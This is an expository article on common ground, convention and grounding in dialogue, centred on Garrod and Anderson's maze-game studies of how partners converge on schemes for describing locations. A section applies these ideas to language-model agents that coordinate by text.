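# Common ground and representation alignment in dialogue, from human conversation to language-model agents

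## What two speakers must share to understand each other

Common ground is what the partners in a conversation know or assume, and take each other to know or assume. Psychologists, linguists and philosophers use the idea to explain how people understand one another when their words leave much of the meaning open. In this research, alignment is the match between two speakers' words, or between how they represent what they are talking about. (Alignment can also mean the fit between an AI system's goals and human values, which is a different subject.) Both ideas come from research on human conversation, but they also apply to language-model agents, which are language models that act in a task over many turns, often with a partner they can reach only by sending messages.

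A grid of nine boxes shows the difficulty. Anna and Ben sit in separate rooms, each with a copy of the grid. They name a box by its row number and then its position in that row, counting from the left, but Anna numbers the rows from the top and Ben from the bottom. The table gives Anna's label for each box first, then Ben's.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1-1 / 3-1 | 1-2 / 3-2 | 1-3 / 3-3 |
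| **Centre** | 2-1 / 2-1 | 2-2 / 2-2 | 2-3 / 2-3 |
| **Bottom** | 3-1 / 1-1 | 3-2 / 1-2 | 3-3 / 1-3 |

Anna and Ben each have a good description scheme, meaning a way of picturing a structure together with rules for putting positions in it into words. Anna numbers the rows from the top, and Ben numbers them from the bottom. Anna tells Ben that her counter is at 1-3 and asks him to put his on the same box. Her counter is at the top right, but he puts his at the bottom right, even though neither has said anything false or misheard a word. If their earlier exchanges all concerned the centre row, where the labels coincide, those exchanges succeeded and may have given them reason to be confident.

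Garrod and Anderson (1987), in *Saying what you mean in dialogue*, point out that "C 3" names the centre of a five-by-five grid under at least four schemes, one for each corner from which a speaker might start counting. In their maze game, some pairs reserved the word "row" for horizontal lines of boxes and others reserved it for vertical ones, both of which English allows.

### Who rings back?

Anna and Ben face a coordination problem: each does best by fitting their choice to the other's, and more than one combination of choices would work. The standard example comes from Lewis's *Convention* (1969), which tries to explain how language could rest on convention when nobody ever explicitly agreed on it. Two people are talking on the telephone when the line goes dead, and both want to continue. If both ring back, each gets a busy signal, and if both wait, nothing happens. Suppose each gets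 1 point if one rings and the other waits, and 0 otherwise. There are then two equilibria, or combinations in which neither person could do better by changing only their own action. In one, the first person rings and the second waits, and in the other they swap roles. Both equilibria give each person the same points, so the points give them no reason to prefer one over the other.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) describes a variant in which the caller pays for the call, so calling earns 1 and waiting earns 2. The two people's interests now conflict a little, but both equilibria remain because each person would rather pay than not talk. Description schemes often involve the same kind of conflict. Ben may find his own numbering easier but still prefer Anna's to the two of them using different ones.

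When a phone call is cut off, whether one speaker should ring back depends on what she expects the other to do. His choice depends on what he expects of her, so she has to work out what he expects her to do, which depends on what he thinks she expects of him, and so on with no natural place to stop. Lewis thought that people rarely hold expectations above about the fourth order, and that a situation that justifies a high-order expectation will usually justify the low-order ones directly. But each step only raises another question about what the other person expects, so more reasoning of this kind will never tell her whether to ring, and she needs something outside it to decide.

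A prior agreement would give the callers matching expectations, but they can't make one now that the line is dead. Language could not have begun with an agreement either. As Lepore and Stone recount in *David Lewis on Convention*, Bertrand Russell and W. V. Quine both saw that the parties to a first agreement about meanings would have needed a language to make it in. Lewis considers three sources of matching expectations that require no discussion.

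One is salience, which he took from the economist Thomas Schelling. Schelling asked students where and when they would go to meet a stranger in New York City if the two could not communicate beforehand. According to the American Economic Association, many chose noon under the clock at Grand Central Station. The salient option need not be the best one, but it must stand out in a way that both people notice and expect each other to notice. On the grid, salience is a weak guide. A reader of English may find it obvious to start at the top, while someone who thinks of the rows as floors of a building may just as naturally start at the bottom.

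Precedent is a second source, since speakers can repeat what worked last time. Lewis saw that precedents can be ambiguous. Suppose that yesterday I rang you, the line dropped, and I rang back. Today you ring me and the line drops again. Yesterday's success fits both "I ring back" and "the original caller rings back", but today I should ring under the first rule and you should ring under the second. Anna and Ben's early success in the centre row is ambiguous in the same way, because it fits both of their schemes. More precedents help if they differ from one another, so the pair would learn more from one exchange about a corner box, checked against the box itself, than from ten about the centre.

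When enough precedents agree, they can become a convention. In Lewis's home town of Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone system used to cut off local calls after three minutes, and residents came to follow the rule that the original caller rang back. A rule that the older party should ring would have worked almost as well. On Lewis's first, rough definition, a regularity in a group's behaviour is a convention if everyone conforms to it, everyone expects the others to conform, and everyone prefers to conform provided the others do. His fuller definition also requires that people would have preferred to follow some incompatible regularity if the others had followed it, and that all of this is common knowledge in the group.

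This account is still arguably the received view in philosophy, according to *Convention for One Thought* (2026), which extends it to a single person coordinating with their past and future selves. It has also drawn plenty of criticism. Tyler Burge, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, objected by imagining an isolated society whose members believe that theirs is the only possible language. Their language is still conventional, so people can follow a convention without knowing that it has an alternative. Anna may be doing this with the grid. If it has never occurred to her that rows could run upwards, she will not think to ask.

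The conventions of English don't help her either, because they don't specify where to start counting. Garrod and Anderson concluded more generally that a community's conventions may supply only a default meaning, which two people in a conversation can override with local and temporary conventions of their own.

### Mutual knowledge and common ground

Suppose an experimenter gives Anna and Ben identical slips of paper that say "count from the top", but tells neither about the other's slip. They will understand each other, but Anna has no reason to expect this. If Ben gives an odd answer, she cannot tell whether he has made a mistake or is using another scheme. Both have the information, but it is not common ground because neither knows that the other has it. *Unconfounding Common Ground* bases a rule for experiments on this distinction, which is to keep constant the information that both partners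 have and vary only whether it is common. Otherwise, what looks like an effect of common ground may come only from both partners knowing the same thing.

Philosophers call the stronger condition mutual knowledge, or common knowledge. Garrod and Anderson use Gilbert Harman's recursive definition, in which two people mutually know a fact when both know it and both know that they mutually know it. Because the definition refers to itself, it can be expanded indefinitely. If two people mutually know that the rows start at the top, then both know it, both know that both know it, both know that both know that both know it, and so on.

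Nobody could store common ground as a full list of what each person knows about what the others know. In *Common Ground*, Clark (2025) calculates that the first four levels of this nested knowledge contain 30 separate propositions for two people, 120 for three, and more than 11,000 for a party of nine tourists and a guide. A formulation that goes back to Lewis avoids this growth by using a shared basis. Both people have information about some event, the event indicates to each that both have information about it, and it also indicates the fact in question. If Anna says "I'm counting from the top" and Ben answers "so will I", their exchange is such a basis, and neither has to work through the levels.

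Clark's definition of common ground includes whatever the members of a group *believe* they share, whether they know it, perceive it or only assume it. Unlike knowledge, a belief can be false, so two people can each believe they number things the same way when they don't, and speak accordingly. Clark also separates common ground by its source. Personal common ground comes from experiences that particular people have had together, especially their conversations. Communal common ground comes from belonging to the same community, so two paediatricians who have just met can take a great deal of medicine for granted.

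### Grounding

People maintain their common ground by grounding, which means exchanging evidence to establish that one has understood what the other said. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, illustrate this with a recorded conversation. A man they call Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she says "no". On their analysis, Alan had only presented his question when he uttered it. He succeeded in asking it once Barbara had accepted it, and her "no" was the evidence that she had.

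Perfect understanding is out of reach, so *Contributing to Discourse* (Clark and Schaefer, 1989) sets the standard at understanding "well enough for current purposes". This standard is called the grounding criterion, and speakers need stronger evidence of understanding to meet it when the stakes are higher. In an example from Brennan's *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, someone who really hates being stood up in public will want strong evidence before treating a meeting as arranged.

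Lewis's arithmetic shows how steeply the confidence a player needs can rise. If both equilibria pay the same and a mismatch carries no penalty, a player should choose an option when more than 50 per cent confident that the partner will choose it too. Suppose instead that the first option pays 3 if both choose it but loses the player 26 if the partner does not follow, while the second pays 1 if both choose it and otherwise nothing. If *p* is the player's confidence that the partner will choose the first option, that option is worth 3*p* − 26(1 − *p*) and the second is worth 1 − *p*. The first is better only when *p* is above 0.9.

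The kind of evidence matters as well as the amount. In face-to-face talk, people show understanding by nodding, saying "uh huh", keeping their eyes on the speaker and carrying on with a fitting next turn. When the exact words count, they repeat them. Clark and Brennan report that customers calling British directory enquiries read the number back more than 70 per cent of the time. Repetition suits a telephone number because it confirms that the listener heard correctly, but it would not have shown whether Anna and Ben were using the same scheme for the grid. Had Ben replied "one-three, okay", Anna would have heard her own label and felt reassured. Clark and Brennan list alternative descriptions among the ways of confirming what a speaker is referring to. Asking "Top right?" would have worked much better, because it would have shown Anna how Ben interpreted the label.

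### Same words, same scheme, same picture

Alignment between two speakers can therefore mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. The speakers may use the same words, use the same scheme for describing things, or have the same picture of the situation, including where the counters are, which moves are possible, and what remains to be done.

Anna and Ben use opposite numberings, so they share only the words. They both say "one-three" but believe Anna's counter is in different places.

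If Anna and Ben both number the grid's rows from the top, but Anna says "row two, box three" where Ben says "line two, square three", they use different vocabulary for the same numbering scheme. If Anna's copy of the grid also has a barrier that Ben's lacks, their pictures of the grid differ too. Ben may then send her along a route she cannot take, even though she understands his directions completely.

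Two speakers can also share the picture without describing it the same way. Anna says "I'm in the top right corner", Ben says "so you're at three-three, the way I count", and both know exactly where she is. Garrod and Anderson's players had four broad ways of describing a single point, and a listener could identify the right place from any of them.

These cases show why alignment is hard to measure. Repeated words are easy to count, but the count is direct evidence only of the first kind of alignment. Success in the task is better evidence of a shared picture, but it may not show which scheme the speakers are using, as with the centre row. Whether one kind of alignment tends to produce the others is an empirical question. According to the interactive alignment model, a theory of dialogue, it does. Work on conceptual pacts, which are temporary agreements between particular partners on how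 to conceive of and name a thing, gives more weight to what the partners have accepted from each other.

### What a language-model agent has to go on

An agent in a shared task works from its instructions, its own observations, and the messages so far. In the usual text-only setup, agents share no screen and cannot point or use tone of voice. Of the media that Clark and Brennan compare, the closest is the keyboard teleconference, which they credit with three useful properties: messages arrive at about the time the sender produces them, turns stay in order, and either party can reread what the other wrote. People talking face to face cannot review earlier turns in this way, but they share a setting, see and hear each other, and can send and receive at the same time.

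Agents that communicate in text mostly lose the kinds of evidence that take little effort to give. A person who is unsure of a description can say it with a rising tone and wait for a nod, but an agent has to put the doubt into words, and its partner has to use part of a message to answer. Agents also can't exchange puzzled looks, so one that misreads "row one" and acts on it gives no sign of trouble until its next message, and perhaps not even then. The written record partly compensates because it preserves exact wording. An agent can compare a new description with one from ten turns earlier, provided the software still supplies the earlier message.

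Clark doubts that a chatbot can have much common ground with a person. It has no biography, which limits personal common ground, and the only community an English-speaking chatbot shares with its users is that of English speakers. By contrast, two agents that run on the same model have identical training, so they share a vocabulary and, given the same prompt, much the same tendencies. Salience should therefore be a more reliable guide for them than for two strangers, at least when both need to do the same thing. If the model tends to number rows from the top, both copies will probably do so without discussion. Identical tendencies are a problem in the case of the broken telephone call, because both callers are apt to ring at once or wait together. They need a difference in their circumstances, such as which of them placed the call, and a rule like Oberlin's that uses it.

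Training also doesn't give one copy information about what the other is observing. If a barrier appears only on the first agent's map, the second agent can get that information only through a message. Identical training is also not enough for common ground, for the same reason that the two private slips of paper were not. An agent may have no information that its partner is a copy, or that the partner has received the same instructions. Schelling's experiments could deal with this by stating in everyone's instructions that everyone had the same ones, and a designer can put the same statement in two agents' prompts. But for anything the agents observe after the task begins, they have to build the shared basis themselves, through messages that both can read.

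## The 1987 maze game: four ways to describe the same layout

In the maze game, two players sit in separate rooms and talk over headsets. Their screens show the same maze, made of small boxes connected by paths. Each player has a marker in one box and a goal in another, and can't see the other player's marker or goal. They take turns moving their own markers one box at a time, and they win when both markers are on their goals at the same moment.

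Gates block about half of the paths on each screen, and a player who tries to cross one bounces back and collects two penalty points. Players open gates with switches, which are boxes marked S. Each screen has its own gates and switches, and a player's switches work only when the partner enters them. If Ben moves into a box that has an S on Anna's screen, every closed path in Anna's maze opens and every open one closes, but his own gates don't change. He cannot see her switches, so he may reverse her gates by accident, or not know that he is next to the box she needs him to enter.

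*Semantic and social-pragmatic aspects of meaning in task-oriented dialogue* (Anderson, 1983) works through the opening of a typical game. With Anna and Ben as the players, Anna starts in the second row from the top, second box from the left, and Ben starts in the same row, fifth from the left. Both goals are three rows further down. Anna goes first. She has no path above her and a gate to her right, so she checks with Ben that the box below her is not one of his switches, and moves down. A gate now blocks her way further down. Ben has gates to his right and below him, so he can only go left. The box to his left is one of Anna's switches, so she tells him to go there. When he does, the path below her opens and she can take another step towards her goal, but she will then meet another gate and need his help again.

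Anna has to know where Ben is to tell whether he can reach a switch, and if he can't, she has to tell him where to find it. The markers keep moving, so the players soon have to describe their positions again. The program could also display the partner's marker, but Anderson analysed only games with that option off, since players who can see each other's markers don't need to describe them. The computer logged every move, so the experimenters could compare each description with the box it referred to.

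Garrod and Anderson recorded 56 games by 29 pairs of Glasgow undergraduates and extracted 1,396 descriptions of locations, about 25 a game. The members of each pair were the same sex and already knew each other. Many came from psychology classes, and Anderson recruited others who were playing computer games in the university refectory. This is a narrow sample. Friends with similar educations start with a lot of common ground, so strangers might have taken longer to settle on a scheme, or settled on different ones.

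There were also four types of game, which Garrod and Anderson pooled for most of their analyses. Eight pairs played a plain version on symmetrical mazes. Ten pairs faced a monster, a computer-controlled third player that chased whoever was nearest and ended the game if it caught them. Eight pairs played on mazes of unusual shape. The last three pairs were people who had played a month earlier, each now matched with someone who had favoured a different kind of description.

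### One box, four descriptions

Garrod and Anderson sorted the descriptions into four schemes by the mental operations each seemed to require. Their examples all refer to the same box, in the fourth column from the left and the third row from the bottom.

| Scheme | Share of descriptions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Path | 36.8% | "See the bottom right, go two along and two up" |
| Co-ordinate | 23.4% | "I'm on the third row and fourth column" |
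| Line | 22.5% | "Third bottom line, third box from the right" |
| Figural | 17.3% | "See the rectangle at the bottom right, I'm in the top left-hand corner" |

A path description traces a route through the maze from an obvious starting point, usually a corner. A line description names one line of boxes and then a place along it. A co-ordinate description names two lines that cross. Most speakers who used co-ordinates shortened them to a code, with a letter for the column and a number for the row. A figural description identifies a shape in the maze and then a part of that shape.

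The examples also differ in what they count. "Two up" and "third bottom line" mean the same row because the path speaker counts moves and the line speaker counts boxes. Anderson points out that partners who differ on this could easily confuse each other, since a listener who counts the wrong thing ends up one box off.

Garrod and Anderson argue that each scheme depends on a different mental model of the maze, which keeps some relations between the boxes and leaves out others. The line model is a set of parallel lines, each with its boxes in order. Three-quarters of line descriptions used horizontal lines, 22 per cent vertical and 3 per cent diagonal. The co-ordinate model includes only the order of the rows and the order of the columns, not the paths. One pair who used letters and numbers knew the board game Battleships and had borrowed its system.

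In the figural model, players treat the maze as a set of shapes and often have to invent names for them. One man described his box as the only one on the extreme right, and his partner asked whether it was "like a right indicator", which Anderson takes to be a cyclist's arm signal. Two other limbs stuck out on that side, and the pair soon talked about the top, middle and bottom right indicators, terms that an outsider joining at that point would have had trouble following.

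The path model, like an underground map, records which boxes connect and how many steps apart they are, but not how close they are on the screen. This causes trouble when two boxes are close together but no direct path joins them. One pair of women had been describing their positions by routes from the bottom corners when one of them reached a box just above the bottom left corner. The route there from the corner was long and winding. She could have said "two above the bottom left-hand corner", but in her scheme "two up" meant two steps along a path that didn't exist. Instead she guided her partner up the screen piece by piece: "There's a box and then there's a gap", then more boxes until she got to her position. The next description in that game used the gap as a landmark.

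Gaps did not always stop path speakers in this way. Anderson quotes another path speaker, whose goal was two boxes straight above her with a space in between. She said she wanted to go "two above myself", and added that because of the empty space she would have to go a long way round. The path model apparently made the short description awkward but still possible. Line and co-ordinate speakers could count across a gap without mentioning it, and on an irregular maze a co-ordinate code has labels for places with no box.

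These models are inferences from what people said. Anderson considers a simpler account, in which players have no lasting model and pick whatever description suits the box they are in. If so, players would describe boxes in obvious shapes by shape and boxes in obvious rows by row. This account does not easily explain the players who kept to co-ordinates on mazes where many of the co-ordinates were empty, or the woman who described her position at such length when a shorter phrase was available.

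### What to call the bottom row

Garrod and Anderson found finer differences within the line scheme. They looked at how pairs described the maze's middle rows, then at what the same pairs called the rows at its edges.

| A row in the middle | Pairs | Usual name for the row at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| "the second row from the bottom" | 7 | "the bottom row" |
| "the second row" | 6 | "the bottom line", or "the first row" or "the last row" |
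| "the second bottom row" | 2 | "the very bottom row" |
| "row two" | 1 | "row one" |

All of these descriptions are ordinary English, but speakers mostly did not mix them. Garrod and Anderson explain this by treating "second" as a function that takes an ordered series and returns its second member. The pairs supplied that order in different ways.

Pairs who said "the second row from the bottom" treated the rows as a set in no particular order and used "from the bottom" to give them one, so "the bottom row" was also clear. Pairs who said just "the second row" had built the order into the word "row", much as English does with "floor", where "the second floor" doesn't need "from the bottom". If someone turned the maze upside down, "the second row" would still refer to the same row, but "the second row from the bottom" would not. When the pairs who said just "the second row" wanted to mention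 an edge, four of them replaced "row" with "line" and said "the bottom line", while two kept to the numbering and said "first" or "last".

In "the second bottom row", "bottom" has come to mean "counting from the bottom". One player used "fifth bottom row" for a row just below the top of the maze. A pair who talk like this need another way to mark the actual bottom row, so they add "very". "Row two" is more like a name with a number in it, and it goes naturally with "row one".

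From this Garrod and Anderson conclude that each pair used its own small language, in which partners avoided giving one expression two meanings. The evidence is suggestive, but it comes from 16 pairs, only three of whom used the last two forms. The pattern is also only a tendency. In their example of a dialogue that uses "row" and "line" side by side, a player says that he or she is on "the top line" and shortly afterwards on "the top row". Because the counts cover whole dialogues, one talkative player's own consistency could also account for some of the pattern.

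The meanings of other words also varied from pair to pair. Anderson found that "line" could mean only horizontal lines, only vertical lines, any straight run of boxes, the maze's axis of symmetry or an imaginary diagonal. One pair used "row" in both directions, so a box could be "three rows in and four up". This makes little sense if "row" has its usual meaning, but neither player showed any sign of misunderstanding.

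### How similar partners became

To measure how similar partners were, Garrod and Anderson ranked the four schemes by how often each speaker used them, then added up the differences between the two speakers' ranks. Suppose Anna's order is line, path, figural, co-ordinate, and Ben's is line, figural, path, co-ordinate. Path and figural each differ by one place, so the total is 2. Identical orders give 0, opposite orders give 8, and random orders give 5 on average.

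Partners averaged 1.87 in their first game and 1.6 in their second, a little less than one swap of neighbouring places would produce. Garrod and Anderson also took one speaker from each of the 20 pairs and compared each with every other, which gave 190 artificial pairs for each game. Such pairs, called pseudo-dyads, show how alike two people look when they have never talked to each other. They averaged 4.1 in the first game and 4.6 in the second. Garrod and Anderson admit that the measure is crude, because it ignores how much more often a speaker used one scheme than another. But only one of the 40 comparisons between real partners scored above 4.1.

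Agreement between partners on their most-used scheme rose more sharply, from 10 of the 20 pairs in the first game to 19 in the second. If speakers had chosen independently, with each scheme as popular as it actually was, about six pairs would have matched in either game.

The maze may account for some of this. Real partners looked at the same maze, while the speakers in an artificial pair had often looked at different ones, and a maze's shape can influence the choice of scheme. Anderson designed one maze with unbroken columns and broken rows to encourage descriptions by column, and a player on it told her partner almost at once to "do it by vertical lines". Artificial pairs drawn only from games on the same maze would have been a fairer comparison. But a shared maze does not easily explain the rise from 10 pairs to 19, because partners also shared a maze in the first game.

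Garrod and Anderson also used context to sort phrases like "I'm third along", which could belong to a path or a line description. If that context included the pair's neighbouring descriptions, this would have made partners look more consistent than they were. Both researchers checked every description and left out the ambiguous ones, which reduces this risk. Only 12 of the 1,396 descriptions fitted none of the four types.

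Anderson's cluster analysis gives a partial check, because it did not require anyone to assign a description to a scheme. He took 48 games from the same experiments and counted how often each player used each of 38 kinds of expression, such as "row", "corner" or the name of an edge. A program then grouped players with similar vocabularies. Several clustering methods produced much the same six groups. Three used rows, with varying explicitness, one used paths, one used co-ordinates, and one mixed paths with figures. Figural speakers did not form a group of their own. In 29 of the 48 games, both partners fell into the same group. The check is not fully independent, because Anderson chose the 38 kinds of expression after reading the descriptions.

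### From shapes and routes to rows and codes

Partners grew more alike between the first game and the second, and their preferences also moved in a particular direction. The table shows the predominant scheme of 36 speakers in the first game (rows) and the second (columns).

| Began with | Figural | Path | Line | Co-ordinate | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Figural** | 1 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| **Path** | 1 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 14 |
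| **Line** | 0 | 1 | 8 | 0 | 9 |
| **Co-ordinate** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| **All** | 2 | 11 | 12 | 11 | 36 |

Figural descriptions nearly disappeared as a first choice. Of the nine speakers who began with them, five switched to co-ordinates and three to paths. Speakers who began with lines mostly kept using them, while half of those who began with paths switched to one of the two more abstract schemes. Garrod and Anderson think players start with what stands out on the screen, such as a corner or an odd shape, and later move to schemes that impose an order on the maze. Players using an abstract scheme have more to agree on, including which corner to count from, but they seldom reached agreement by negotiating explicitly.

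The five speakers who went from figures to co-ordinates may represent only three pairs, because nearly all partners shared a scheme by the second game. Pooling the game types also makes changes of scheme harder to explain. The ten monster pairs played a practice game on a small maze, four boxes by four, without the monster, and then a game on a larger maze with it. If they changed scheme, the reason may have been the size of the maze or the pressure of the chase rather than their growing experience with each other.

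The abstract schemes saved some talk. Anderson compared 26 games in which both partners clearly favoured one scheme. Line and co-ordinate descriptions took about 2.5 utterances each, counting the question and the acknowledgement, while path descriptions took 3.8 and figural ones 5.0. But co-ordinates were not especially easy to use. Players often counted through the letters and numbers aloud to find the right box, and they paused about once in every four utterances, compared with about once in fifty for line speakers. The ease of line descriptions may partly explain why eight of the nine line speakers kept to their scheme.

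Practice at describing mazes was not enough to produce a co-ordinate code. Anderson gave 16 pairs printed mazes and asked one partner to describe marked boxes while the other, behind a screen, found them on a blank copy. Each pair produced 40 descriptions, well above the average for a game. Path descriptions dominated, and nobody used a code of letters or number pairs, although a few people named a row and a column in full. The uneven spacing or diagonal paths in some of these mazes seemed to make little difference. Anderson suggests that players in the game wanted a short cut because they were trying to reach their goals, whereas the pairs with printed mazes had nothing to do but describe. He did not measure how either group saw its task, so this explanation is untested.

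## How the maze players agreed on a scheme without negotiating it

By the second game nearly every pair shared a favourite scheme, though the players had seldom discussed one. Garrod and Anderson found explicit negotiation in 15 of the 56 games. They counted remarks directly about what a word, letter or number stood for, or about how to picture the maze ("imagine it as a grid"). In nine of the 15 games, the pair had played a whole game before negotiating, and in the other six they had given about seven descriptions first. Thirteen of the discussions were about co-ordinates, two were about lines, and none were about paths or shapes.

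The agreements did not hold well either, as the scheme a pair negotiated predicted only 59 per cent of their later descriptions in that game. Garrod and Anderson conclude that explicit negotiation is neither popular nor effective. The counts support the claim that it is unpopular, but the claim that it is ineffective is less secure. Players usually negotiated after running into trouble, so the pairs who negotiated were probably those finding the task hardest, and nobody knows how they would have done without the discussion. There is also no comparable figure for how long schemes lasted in the other 41 games.

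Even a deliberate agreement can leave out something important. The pair who borrowed their code from Battleships set it up in a few seconds. One player said they had a six-by-six matrix and recited the letters A to F, the other recited the numbers 1 to 6, and the first said "Correct" and reported being at C5. Neither mentioned whether the letters ran across or down, or which corner was A1. They presumably understood each other anyway because both knew the board game.

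### Answering in the scheme just heard

Garrod and Anderson explain most of the agreement with a principle they call output/input co-ordination. Speakers base each utterance on the same model of the maze and the same rules for using words that they needed to interpret their partner's last relevant utterance.

Suppose Ben says he is in the third row, second box. To find him, Anna has to decide what counts as a row and which row is first. She then uses this working scheme to describe her own position. If her description doesn't fit what Ben had in mind, he can restate it in his own scheme, which Anna then has to interpret. They repeat this until neither has anything to correct.

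One recorded pair shows what happens when a speaker breaks the principle. Their first six descriptions all counted rows from an edge and boxes along the row, as in B's "Second row from the top, second box on the right" and A's "Third from the left, bottom row". Then A reported being in the third row from the top, "second right". The row part followed the shared scheme, but "second right" is short for "second right box", in which "right" has come to mean "counting from the right", much as "bottom" did in "the second bottom row". B replied "Second box on the right?", which put that part back into the shared scheme. A's next description, "Top row, second from the left", also followed the scheme, but in the one after it, "Third row, at the left", A didn't name an edge to count the rows from. B asked whether A meant the third row "from the very top on the very left". From then on A kept to the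 scheme.

B may have asked these questions simply because "third row, at the left" does not specify whether to count from the top or the bottom. A listener with no preferred scheme might have asked the same thing. B's correction is also not a pure example of the old scheme, since "very top" is the kind of phrase that Garrod and Anderson associate with pairs who say "the second bottom row".

Players who follow the principle do not have to stop the game to agree on terms, because each description they give in play also tests the scheme. They also do not have to keep a separate record of how their partner thinks. Anna counts from the top because that was how she made sense of what Ben said, and she uses the same rules for speaking and listening, so she does not need to remind herself that Ben counts that way. In Lewis's terms, the last description is a precedent, and it is so recent that the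 players hardly need to reason about each other's expectations.

In *Toward a mechanistic psychology of dialogue*, Pickering and Garrod (2004) argue that two players could still communicate if one pictured the maze as shapes and knew that the other pictured it as paths. But each would have to maintain two models, one for speaking and one for listening, which would be a lot of work. They also propose that the matching is largely automatic, because hearing a description activates a way of representing the maze and so makes the listener more likely to use it next. The maze transcripts cannot show whether the matching is automatic, because a player who matched the partner deliberately would produce the same descriptions.

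Aileen Clark (not the Clark who studied grounding) reports in *The Dynamics of Dialogue in a Restricted Reference Domain* (1989) that Garrod, Anderson and Sanford wrote a computer model that followed the principle and reproduced many of the adult sequences. The model is evidence that a rule this simple could generate such sequences, but not that people use it.

### Letting one partner lead

If both partners follow the principle strictly, they cannot improve their scheme, because trying a better one means not answering in the scheme just used. "Second right" was shorter than the phrase it replaced, but B's question ended its use.

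Pairs can escape if one partner leads. The leader can change the scheme and query anything that doesn't fit it, and the follower adapts to whatever the leader said last. Garrod and Anderson give the example of another pair, also called A and B, who changed scheme twice within nine descriptions.

A first described a box as "two from the bottom" and, after some questioning, as "Second from the left and two up from the bottom row", using "row" for a horizontal line. B answered in a different scheme, reporting being in the "second column from the right and two up". A suggested calling that column four, and B said it was column five. When A next gave a position in the bottom row, B asked "What column?" B then started using "row" for the vertical lines, so that column five became row five. A accepted this without comment and gave the next position as row one, box four from the top. A little later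 A said "row four, box four", and B shortened it to "Four, four". B gave the next position as "Three, three", and A followed with "Five, four". The pair used co-ordinates for all 54 remaining descriptions.

B queried every description from A that did not match B's current scheme, while A, on Garrod and Anderson's reading, queried none of B's. The roles of leader and follower were not strict, though, since A was the first to give a column a number. In the "second right" pair, B was also the leader but used the role to keep the scheme as it was.

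Garrod and Anderson analyse only these two pairs in this way, and they do not count how many others had a leader. Clark adds only that it was "not uncommon" among the adults for one speaker to introduce all the new schemes.

### Eight ways to number a grid

Number pairs are short because they leave out which corner the count starts from and whether the row or the column comes first. The players who ended up with "Five, four" had already settled some of this. If their maze was six columns wide, as the larger ones were, they were counting from the left when they called the second column from the right "column five". The vertical direction is less certain. When A reported being in box four from the top, B answered "one, three", and A replied "One, four". On a maze six rows deep, the fourth box from the top is the third from the bottom, so B may have been counting upwards, or may just have misheard.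 A's next description was "row four, box four", and B's reply of "Four, four" is consistent with either explanation.

Partners in such exchanges assume their schemes are identical as long as each can interpret what the other says. Garrod and Anderson call this assumption "falsification definite" because partners may find out that their schemes differ, but no number of successful exchanges will prove that they are the same.

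A five-by-five grid allows eight coordinate schemes, because players can count from any of the four corners and give either the row or the column first. Suppose Anna starts at the top left and gives the row first. For each scheme Ben might be using, the table shows where he will look when she says "(1,2)" and how many of the 25 labels mean the same box to both of them.

| Ben starts at | Ben's first number | Where Ben looks for "(1,2)" | Labels that match Anna's |
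|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | Row | Top row, second from left | 25 |
| Top right | Row | Top row, second from right | 5 (middle column) |
| Bottom left | Row | Bottom row, second from left | 5 (middle row) |
| Bottom right | Row | Bottom row, second from right | 1 (centre) |
| Top left | Column | Left column, second from top | 5 (diagonal from top left) |
| Top right | Column | Right column, second from top | 1 (centre) |
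| Bottom left | Column | Left column, second from bottom | 1 (centre) |
| Bottom right | Column | Right column, second from bottom | 5 (diagonal from top right) |

"(1,2)" refers to a different box under each of the eight schemes. "(1,1)" refers only to the four corners, because the order of the numbers makes no difference there, and "(3,3)" always refers to the centre box. So if Anna and Ben can check a label against the box itself, "(1,2)" identifies the scheme, "(1,1)" narrows it down to two, and "(3,3)" rules out none. Only seven other labels identify the scheme: (2,1), (1,4), (4,1), (2,5), (5,2), (4,5) and (5,4). The remaining 16, including "(1,1)", each narrow it down to two.

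All this depends on checking the box, because an "okay" from Ben would fit any of the eight schemes. Her next move may not help either, because two boxes that are neighbours under one of these schemes are neighbours under all of them. "(1,2)" followed by "(1,3)" sounds like an ordinary step whichever way Ben is counting.

A real maze offers more clues, because some paths and boxes are missing and Ben may find that the move Anna describes is impossible. But the mazes in the plain version were symmetrical from left to right, so if one partner counted columns from the left and the other from the right, every description would have made sense to both. An action with a visible result would expose the mismatch. For example, if Anna asked Ben to enter the switch at (1,2), he would go to the box he knows by that name, and her gates would stay shut.

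The chance of catching a mismatch also depends on where the players are in the maze. If Ben differs from Anna only in counting rows from the bottom, checking one box picked at random would miss the problem one time in five, and checking two picked independently would miss it one time in 25. But a marker moves one box at a time, so a player travelling along the middle row, which has the same number in both schemes, could give five descriptions in succession without revealing the mismatch.

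Garrod and Anderson use this risk of hidden mismatches to explain why pairs turned to the abstract schemes only later. It would also explain why nearly all the negotiation was about co-ordinates.

Descriptions tied to visible landmarks can hide a mismatch too. Pickering and Garrod reprint a dialogue from the 1987 games between two players, A and B. A is in the second box from the left, one step up from the bottom. A counts boxes and calls this "two along", while B counts the links between boxes and calls it "one along". Early on, B asks whether A is one along and one up, A says "Yeah", and they continue the game. Twenty-eight utterances later, B describes the position as one along again, and this time A objects, "I'm not in the first box, I'm in the second box". A then explains that the first box counts as one up, which makes the position two along and two up, and B says "I see where you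 are". A's original description, "two along from the bottom one up", had added to the confusion by counting boxes in one direction and steps in the other.

Pickering and Garrod point out that the players could do most of this repair without working out what their partner was thinking. Each player noticed that a description did not fit and rephrased it. The exception came near the start, when A stopped to ask, "I take it we've got identical mazes?" The check was sensible, but the misunderstanding did not come from a difference between the mazes.

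### Copying a scheme and understanding it

Clark gave the maze game to 42 pairs of children from two Glasgow schools, 14 pairs each at ages 8, 10 and 12. After a short practice in which they could see each other's markers, the children played two or three recorded games, the first without the monster and the others with it. They produced 1,332 descriptions. Clark compared the speakers' rankings of the four schemes using the same measure as in the adult study, on which 0 is a perfect match.

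| Age | Difference between partners | Difference between children who had not played together | Co-ordinate share of descriptions | Players who changed main scheme after game 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.69 | 3.18 | 3% | 46% |
| 10 | 1.60 | 3.35 | 11% | 24% |
| 12 | 1.68 | 3.88 | 17% | 18% |

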